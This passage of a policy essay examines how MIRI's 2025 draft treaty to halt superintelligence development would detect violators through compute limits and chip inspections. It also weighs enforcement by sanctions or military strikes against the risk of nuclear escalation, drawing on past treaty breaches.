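An agreement to limit AI would have to specify how members would catch violators and respond to them. The draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025 is one of the most detailed attempts to do this. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence, while people could keep using existing AI.

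The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also ban research that could produce superintelligence with less computing power or make cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would track chips and check what they were computing, and members would protect whistleblowers and share intelligence.

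Very few factories can make the best chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the start. Chips that companies had already sold would be harder to find, and research would be the hardest to monitor, because a few people can do it in an ordinary office. If researchers secretly found a much more efficient way to train models, a cluster too small for anyone to notice might be enough to train a dangerous one.

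Under the draft, the response to violators starts with trade restrictions, sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council. If these fail, or if there is no time for them, members may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. A state that does this must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. It is doubtful that such force would be lawful against a country outside the treaty.

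#### Would an agreed strike be less likely to start a war?

A strike agreed to under the treaty would probably be safer than the one Stokes wants officials to consider. Before any attack, the violator would have known the limit and would usually have faced complaints and sanctions. It would also lose less by giving in. Under MAIM, as the RAND commentary pointed out, a state that yields loses its AI program while its rival may carry on. Under the treaty, the countries making the threat would have stopped too, so the violator would be accepting the same limits as everyone else. It would also face a coalition, so resistance would be less likely to succeed.

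Much of this advantage would disappear once the attack began, because the violator's leaders would still be confused about its scale and under pressure to hit back. A government that had broken the treaty would have little reason to keep its promise not to retaliate, and a country that never signed would not have made that promise.

Who breaks the treaty probably matters more than the treaty itself. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after a chemical attack. Syria had joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, and it had no nuclear weapons. Washington warned Russia, which had troops in the country, and neither Syria nor Russia struck back at American forces. A small country with a secret data center might not strike back either.

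When a nuclear power has broken a treaty, other countries have not answered with force. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons program. The treaty had no inspections, and the West learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The United States and Britain responded with private diplomatic pressure. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty that banned both countries' intermediate-range missiles, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from it.

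The earlier invented figures, in which each strike carries a 4 percent risk of nuclear war, also give a rough idea of a treaty's benefit. If agreed rules and warnings halved the chance of retaliation, the risk per strike would fall to 2 percent. But a treaty might have to last for decades. If there were a 3 percent chance each year that members would have to strike a nuclear-armed violator, they could expect 0.9 such strikes over thirty years, with a total risk of nuclear war of about 1.8 percent. That is less than the 4 percent risk from one unilateral strike, although the comparison would change if a government acting alone never attacked, or attacked several times.

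MIRI's draft treaty lets a single member act on credible evidence. If the United States alone decided that China was cheating and bombed a data center there, China would face almost the same raid as it would without a treaty. Members could instead require an international body to confirm the violation first. The strike would then be harder to dismiss as an American power grab, but confirmation would take time, and China would try to block any decision against itself.

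The United States and China might deter each other from cheating on a treaty by threatening to resume AI development, without any bombing. The countries in Abraham and colleagues' model punish cheating this way, which can work if they detect the cheating quickly. The threat suits a government that mainly fears Chinese dominance, because resuming the race restores its chance of winning, but it doesn't suit Yudkowsky or MIRI, who think the race itself could kill everyone. People who fear extinction therefore have a stronger reason to want a treaty backed by military force than people who fear a rival.

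Both groups could use Patell and Guest's idea of keeping chips in other countries. If the United States and China each placed most of their AI chips in countries that the other trusted, the hosts could cut off a violator's computing power without anyone attacking its territory. This would not stop a project running on chips hidden at home, so inspectors would still have to find those.
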